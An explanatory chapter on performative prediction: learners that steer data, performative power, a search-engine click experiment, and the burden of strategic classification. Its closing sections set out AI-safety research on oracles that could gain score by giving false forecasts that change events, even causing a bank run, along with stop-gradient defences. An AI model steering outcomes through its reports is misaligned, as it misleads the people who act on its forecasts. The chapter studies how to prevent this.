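| Model in use | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.0% |
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% |
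| Optimal | 75.0% | 67.5% |

The overstatement lowers the learner's loss because it causes more defaults among applicants with a bad credit history, and a more extreme default rate is easier to predict. The miscalibration adds 0.0056 to the loss, but the more extreme default rates subtract 0.0102. Applicants with a good credit history default less often, 32.5 percent of the time instead of 35.7, so the gap between the two groups widens while the overall default rate stays at 50 percent.

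In this example the learner exploits the way borrowers respond, and no borrower games the model, whereas work on strategic classification usually treats the applicants as the manipulators. People *game* a model when they change their data to get a better prediction. A learner *steers* when it chooses a model partly for its effect on the data. A model can also change what people do without anyone intending it. The stable model raises the default rate from 60 to 64.3 percent, but a learner that retrains takes the default rate as given, so it didn't choose the model for that effect.

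A learner can also steer outcomes by understating a risk. Suppose a school system gives extra help to students with a high predicted risk of dropping out. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, such predictions should be self-negating if the help works. Let heads mean dropping out, and set ε to −0.3. Among students marked as high-risk, 60 percent would drop out without any predictions. The stable model predicts 57.7 percent, and 57.7 percent drop out. The optimal model predicts 56.3 percent, and 58.1 percent drop out. A learner that optimizes only for accuracy would therefore understate the risk, because help makes these students harder to predict. This lowers its expected loss by only about 0.0003, but the students who miss out on help lose more than that.

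### Learning and steering

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) distinguishes two ways for a firm to choose a model. In *ex-ante optimization*, the firm chooses the model that best fits the data an earlier model produced, as in a single round of retraining. In *ex-post optimization*, it minimizes the performative risk and so chooses an optimal model.

The running example in *Performative Power* is a video platform that predicts how long each viewer will watch each channel. The platform can make its predictions more accurate by learning which channels viewers already like. It can also steer behavior, either by rewarding creators for consistent videos, whose popularity is easier to predict, or by recommending addictive content. Hardt and colleagues focus on accuracy but note that the same distinction between learning and steering applies to other objectives. For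 example, a platform can fit its choices to past revenue or try to change what people will pay for.

An outsider can't always tell from a model which method the learner used. The optimal coin model can be identified because it is miscalibrated on its own data. But in the threshold example, where applicants can raise their scores with effort, the threshold of 0.7 is both stable and optimal. The learner might have chosen it for its effect on applicants, or might have started there and found no reason to change it. The applicants face the same threshold in both cases, so the difference matters more for judging the learner's intentions than for measuring the effect.

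### Performative power

A firm can gain by steering only if its choices affect people. Hardt and colleagues measure this ability with *performative power*. Let z(u) be person u's data as they are now, and let z_f(u) be what the data would be if the firm took action f. Then

P = the largest value, over the available actions f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u),

where the average runs over all people u and over any randomness in their responses.

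An investigator has to decide which people, actions and data to consider. On the video platform, these might be creators and the features of their videos, or viewers and the hours they spend on a certain genre. The definition doesn't require knowing what the firm wants, who its competitors are or how its market works. This is its main attraction for regulators, who have struggled to define markets in which a service is free to users and advertisers pay.

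In the coin example, suppose the learner currently uses the stable model and can choose any θ from 0 to 1/2. Choosing θ = 1/2 has the largest effect, raising the lean from 0.143 to 0.25. This changes the outcome of about 10.7 percent of tosses, so P is about 0.107.

If θ_E is any model that the firm gets by ex-ante optimization, then

PR(θ_E) − PR(θ_O) ≤ 4G_z P,

where G_z, as before, is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The proof uses the fact that the data from any model are within P of the current data, so the data from any two models are within 2P of each other. Swapping one set of data for the other then changes a model's loss by at most 2G_z P. The proof makes this swap once for θ_E and once for θ_O, for a total of 4G_z P. On the old data in between, θ_E does at least as well as θ_O by construction.

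For a stable model that is already in use, the factor of 4 drops to 1. Its own data are the current data, so the data need to be swapped only for θ_O, whose data are within P of the current data. The bound for the coin is then 0.107, but the actual gain is 0.0046. Power gives only an upper bound on what a firm can gain by steering. In Piliouras and Yu's regression, for example, the learner can move the data a long way but can't make them any easier to predict.

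The bound is most informative when P is close to zero. A firm with no performative power can do no better than fit its past data, so it gains nothing by leading. Hardt and colleagues compare such a firm to a *price taker*, such as a wheat farmer who sells at the market price because one farm's harvest won't change it. A firm with performative power is like a *price maker*, whose sales volume affects the price it gets.

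The earlier result for n learners sharing a coin generalizes. If each person picks a firm at random, a symmetric equilibrium approaches a stable point of the single-firm market as the number of firms grows. If the firms collude, they regain the power of a monopoly and all choose an optimal model.

### Monopoly and competition

To see where power comes from, Hardt and colleagues apply the definition to strategic classification. Acceptance gives a person some benefit, and people may also have an outside option, such as another service or doing without. They will spend up to the difference between the two, the *surplus*, on changing their features. If L is the largest distance that one unit of spending can buy, a monopoly's power is at most

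P ≤ 2L × surplus.

A monopoly therefore has no power in this model unless it offers something better than the outside option.

In the threshold example, acceptance is worth 1 and each unit of score costs 5, so applicants will raise their scores by up to 0.2. With a threshold of 0.7, only the fifth of applicants whose original scores are between 0.5 and 0.7 respond. They raise their scores by 0.1 on average, or 0.02 per applicant across the whole population. If an outside option worth 0.5 appears, applicants will raise their scores by at most 0.1, and the population average falls to 0.005. Halving the surplus from acceptance cuts the average change by three quarters because half as many applicants respond and their average increase is half as large.

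Personalization has the opposite effect. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm that can set a separate rule for each person can push everyone to their limit at the same time. If the learner set each applicant's threshold 0.2 above their original score, capped at 1, the average change would be 0.18, nine times as large as with a common threshold. This average measures the learner's power, but a lender that wants accurate decisions would have little reason to use such thresholds, while a platform that profits from people's effort might.

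Competition between just two firms can eliminate each firm's power. In Hardt and colleagues' model, people go to whichever firm offers them more, and prefer the lower threshold if the offers are equal. Firms earn money on qualified people and lose money on unqualified ones, and they consider only thresholds that don't lose money overall. At any profitable threshold, a firm can attract everyone by going slightly lower than its rival, so in a symmetric equilibrium both firms use the lowest threshold that breaks even. If one firm then raises its threshold, people go to its rival, where they face the same threshold as before. So no action the firm would consider affects anyone's features, and P = 0. The same pattern occurs in Bertrand competition, in which two sellers of the same product undercut each other until the price equals the cost.

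Suppose that lenders in the threshold example earn 1 on each qualified applicant and lose 2 on each unqualified one. A monopoly would choose a threshold of 0.7. With two lenders, the threshold falls to 0.45, where each breaks even. Qualified applicants all have scores of at least 0.5, so they no longer have to raise them. But unqualified applicants with scores from 0.25 to 0.45 still raise them to 0.45, so the average change is again 0.02. The two lenders together affect scores as much as the monopoly did, although neither lender has any performative power, aims for this effect, or could remove it alone.

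The result assumes that the services are perfect substitutes and that people switch freely. People who have years of photos or contacts on one platform might put up with a worse deal before they leave, which would give the platform some power to steer them.

### Measuring a search engine's power

Performative power is a maximum over actions, so an experiment that measures the effect of any one action gives a lower bound. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used this approach in *An engine not a camera* to study how much a search engine can redirect traffic by rearranging its results. This question was central to an antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services in its search results and giving its own service a prominent box. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the decision in 2024.

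The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they built a browser extension called Powermeter. When a participant searched, the extension hid the page, applied a randomly chosen arrangement and then showed the page. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for people to notice. One group of searches kept Google's order. In the others, the extension swapped two of the top three results, hid ads or shopping boxes, or combined a swap with hiding. Repeating a search always gave the same arrangement. The extension recorded which position people clicked but not what they searched for.

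Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues dropped clicks from each person's first four days, when people might still have been thinking about the study, and from pages where the extension couldn't reliably identify the results. That left 45,625 clicks, almost 99 percent of them on Google.

In Google's own order, the top result got 43 percent of clicks. When it traded places with the second result, it got 24 percent, a loss of 19 percentage points. Moving it down two places instead lowered its share by 27 points. If the outcome is whether people click on Google's original top result, the 27-point drop shows that Google's performative power is at least 0.27.

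Ads and shopping boxes added to the effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues looked separately at searches where a shopping box normally appears, about 3 percent of the total:

| Change to the page | Share of clicks the top result loses |
|---|---|
| Add the shopping box | 23% |
| Add ads and the box | 44% |
| Add the box and move the result down one place | 53% |
| Add ads and the box and move the result down one place | 66% |

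They then estimated the possible effect on a rival shopping site. Suppose the site gets 80 percent of its traffic from Google, and 70 percent of that while it is among the top two results. If the loss is 66 percent in first place and a fifth smaller in second, a cautious average is the second-place figure, about 53 percent. Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 percent, of the site's traffic. Only the 66 percent comes from the experiment, and the other figures are partly assumptions.

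The experiment also found something close to an echo chamber. Under every arrangement, the top result got the most clicks on average. If a search engine ranked results by clicks, the clicks would therefore support almost any of these orders, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all of them are close to stable. But Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were there, which suggests that Google's order reflects relevance.

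The researchers recruited the participants personally, so other users might respond differently. The European Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom, which gives the result some support. The effect looked even larger on Bing, but those estimates rest on only about 600 searches. The experiment also measures reactions to small changes that people didn't notice. If a search engine kept putting worse results on top, users might learn to scroll down or switch to another engine, which would reduce its power.

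The experiment shows that Google can steer users but not that it does, because an engine that sincerely ranks results by relevance has the same effect on clicks as one that uses the same order to favor its own services. Hardt and colleagues likewise warn that power and harm are different concepts, and that anyone who infers harm from power has to specify which outcomes are bad for people.

### What qualified applicants pay

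In strategic classification there is a natural measure of harm, the cost to people who deserved to be accepted anyway. Milli and colleagues define the *social burden* of a classifier as

the average, over qualified people, of the lowest cost at which they could get accepted.

This counts the cost whether or not a person chooses to pay it, so it doesn't assume that people respond optimally.

At the optimal threshold of 0.7, applicants with original scores between 0.5 and 0.7 have to raise them to be accepted. These applicants make up 40 percent of the qualified, and raising their scores reduces their utility by 0.5 on average. The social burden on qualified applicants is therefore 0.2, a fifth of the benefit of acceptance, which is 1. For an applicant who starts at exactly 0.5, raising the score uses up the whole benefit.

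| Threshold | Learner's error rate | Social burden | Qualified applicants' share of all gaming costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 0.05 | 25% |
| 0.65 | 5% | 0.11 | 56% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0.20 | 100% |

Applicants spend an average of 0.1 each at every threshold in the table, but as the threshold rises, the spending shifts from unqualified to qualified people. At 0.5, only unqualified applicants game, to get a decision they shouldn't. At 0.7, only qualified applicants game. The learner eliminates its errors at this threshold by making these applicants spend to get the decision that their original scores already justified.

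It is hard to blame only one side for this. If nobody could game, the learner would set the threshold at 0.5 and nobody would be burdened. It raises the threshold to 0.7 because unqualified applicants would game a lower one, although none of them ends up gaming.

Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, any classifier that is more accurate after gaming than the one that ignores gaming also has a higher social burden. The Stackelberg threshold has the highest accuracy and the highest burden among the thresholds a reasonable institution would consider. They also prove that, under some further conditions, the thresholds in Nash equilibria form an interval that ends at the Stackelberg threshold. In the example, the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.7. Choosing a lower Nash equilibrium therefore lowers both the burden and the accuracy. At 0.6 the burden is a quarter of what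 it is at 0.7, but one decision in ten is wrong.

An institution may prefer a compromise between ignoring gaming and setting a strict threshold to counter it. Milli and colleagues give the example of an aid agency that uses a classifier to find people in need after a disaster. People in need may find it very hard to change their data, so a strict threshold would exclude them or put a heavy burden on them. But if the agency ignores gaming, it wastes scarce supplies on people who don't need them.

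The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose that raising a score costs a second group of applicants 7.5 per unit instead of 5. Their social burden is then one and a half times as high, so the gap between the groups is 0.025 at a threshold of 0.6 and 0.1 at 0.7. For some of the second group's qualified members, reaching 0.7 would cost more than acceptance is worth to them. Milli and colleagues prove that the gap never shrinks as the threshold rises if one group faces proportionally higher costs. Under mild conditions on costs, the gap grows with the threshold if qualified members of one group tend to have features that make them look less qualified.

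The second pattern appears in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. If every point is equally hard to gain, a stricter threshold widens the gap in burden between the two groups. Because the study uses real scores but assumes how hard they are to raise, it supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

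These conclusions also depend on what counts as gaming. If applicants raise their scores by paying off debts or studying harder, they may become more qualified, and some of the burden may be worth it. A learner can also impose a larger burden than necessary by assuming that people respond perfectly. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, within a broad class of assumptions about behavior, this one leads to the optimal rules with the highest social burden.

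### Predictors that ignore their own influence

Researchers in AI safety have asked whether an AI system could answer questions about the future without steering it. They call such a system an *oracle*. Treutlein and Hudson, writing on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, analyze an oracle that reports the probability p of some event. People act on the report, so the event's actual probability is f(p). For applicants with a poor credit history in the coin example,

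f(p) = 0.45 + 0.3p.

A scoring rule S rewards the oracle for accuracy. S(p, q) is the oracle's expected score when it reports p and the true probability is q. The rule is *strictly proper* if, for any fixed q, reporting q is the only way to maximize the expected score. Negative squared error is strictly proper.

A strictly proper scoring rule makes honest reporting optimal only if q doesn't depend on the report. An oracle that maximizes S(p, f(p)) accounts for its report's influence on the outcome, and in the coin example it reports 75 percent when the true probability is 67.5 percent. Treutlein and Hudson consider this dangerous because people would base their decisions on a false report and because the oracle would be choosing among possible futures.

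They suggest training the oracle with a *stop-gradient* instead. Gradient-based training adjusts a system a little at a time in the direction that raises its score most steeply. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat part of the formula as a constant when computing that direction. With f(p) as the constant, the slope of the score in the coin example is

2(f(p) − p).

The slope is positive if the report is too low and negative if it is too high, so training moves the report toward f(p). Training stops when p = f(p), at 64.3 percent, which is the stable model's prediction. Without the stop-gradient, the slope also includes the steering term, 0.3(2p − 1), which rewards the oracle for changing the outcome. This term is positive at 64.3 percent, so training would continue up to 75 percent.

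### The oracle game

Treutlein and Hudson also describe the two cases as a game. One player chooses the report p, and the other chooses a belief q about how likely the event is. Their payoffs are

reporter: S(p, q);

believer: −½(f(p) − q)².

The believer does best with q = f(p), and the reporter does best with p = q because the scoring rule is strictly proper. So in a Nash equilibrium p = f(p), and the report comes true. If the reporter moves first and knows that the believer will choose f(p), it maximizes S(p, f(p)) instead. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium with an optimal report.

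Treutlein and Hudson suggest that both players could be parts of a single AI system, with one part making predictions and the other, the believer, keeping track of the world. The believer isn't the population, and its only goal is to be right, so we don't have to invent a goal for borrowers. For the same reason, we can't infer from the equilibrium whether the people affected are content with the outcome.

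Whether an oracle behaves like the Nash or the Stackelberg player depends on its training. If it learns from historical records, it gets no reward for influencing events, because its reports can't change the past. If it makes predictions in the world and then adjusts each one toward the observed outcome, it converges to a self-consistent report under suitable assumptions. But if it learns by trying different reports and repeating those that score well, it will learn to favor reports that raise its score by changing the world.

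Steering can also return through the choice of training method. Developers often try several and keep the one with the best results. If they judge the methods by total score over a long period of use, they will favor any method that produces steering, even if every method they try contains a stop-gradient. Treutlein and Hudson also warn that, in new situations, a system may pursue a different objective from the one its training rewarded.

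Having many small forecasters has a similar effect to a stop-gradient. Treutlein and Hudson study a simplified prediction market in which the event depends on the weighted average of the traders' forecasts. In equilibrium, a trader's distance from the true probability is proportional to its weight in the market. In the coin example, a single trader with all the weight overstates the risk by 7.5 percentage points, while a hundred equal traders each overstate it by about 0.04 points. Like a price taker, a small trader does best by being accurate. But if one trader has a large weight, the market's average can be wrong even when the small traders are right.

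### Accurate forecasts that cause harm

A report that comes true may still be a disaster. Suppose an oracle forecasts whether a bank will fail. If the forecast is 20 percent or less, depositors stay calm and the chance of failure is 5 percent. If it is 60 percent or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 97 percent. In between, the chance rises in a straight line. Three forecasts then come true:

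| Forecast | Chance of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.048 |
| 32% | 32% | 0.216 |
| 97% | 97% | 0.029 |

All three are stable. An oracle that retrains ends up at 5 percent if it starts below about 32 percent, and at 97 percent if it starts above that. In the second case, it causes the failure it predicts, so its records show that it was right. The oracle still influences the outcome even though it has no incentive to steer it, and the developers would see no sign of this in the data.

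Treutlein and Hudson accept that self-consistent forecasts can be bad and that there may be several, but they reply that an oracle with a stop-gradient doesn't choose among them based on their effects. Which one it reaches depends on where training starts and how the system searches. But an oracle that maximizes its score after the response to its forecast picks 97 percent every time, because a bank run is the most predictable of the three futures.

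This reply is stronger when harmful forecasts are rarer. If the starting point is drawn uniformly between 0 and 100 percent, retraining leads to the bank run about 68 percent of the time, which is better than always but still not safe. Suppose instead that only one self-consistent forecast in a thousand is catastrophic, and that it is also the easiest to get right. An oracle that optimizes over its influence will find it, while one that settles on a self-consistent forecast at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so.

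The stop-gradient also ensures that people get an honest report, and it gives developers ways to influence which forecast the oracle settles on. They can start training from a low forecast, or try to make a safe forecast the only self-consistent one. Even then, an oracle that maximizes its score might move away from the safe forecast, as the optimal coin model does. But Treutlein and Hudson warn that even an oracle with a stop-gradient might influence events to reach a self-consistent forecast. They conclude that the safest oracles would predict only things they can't affect.
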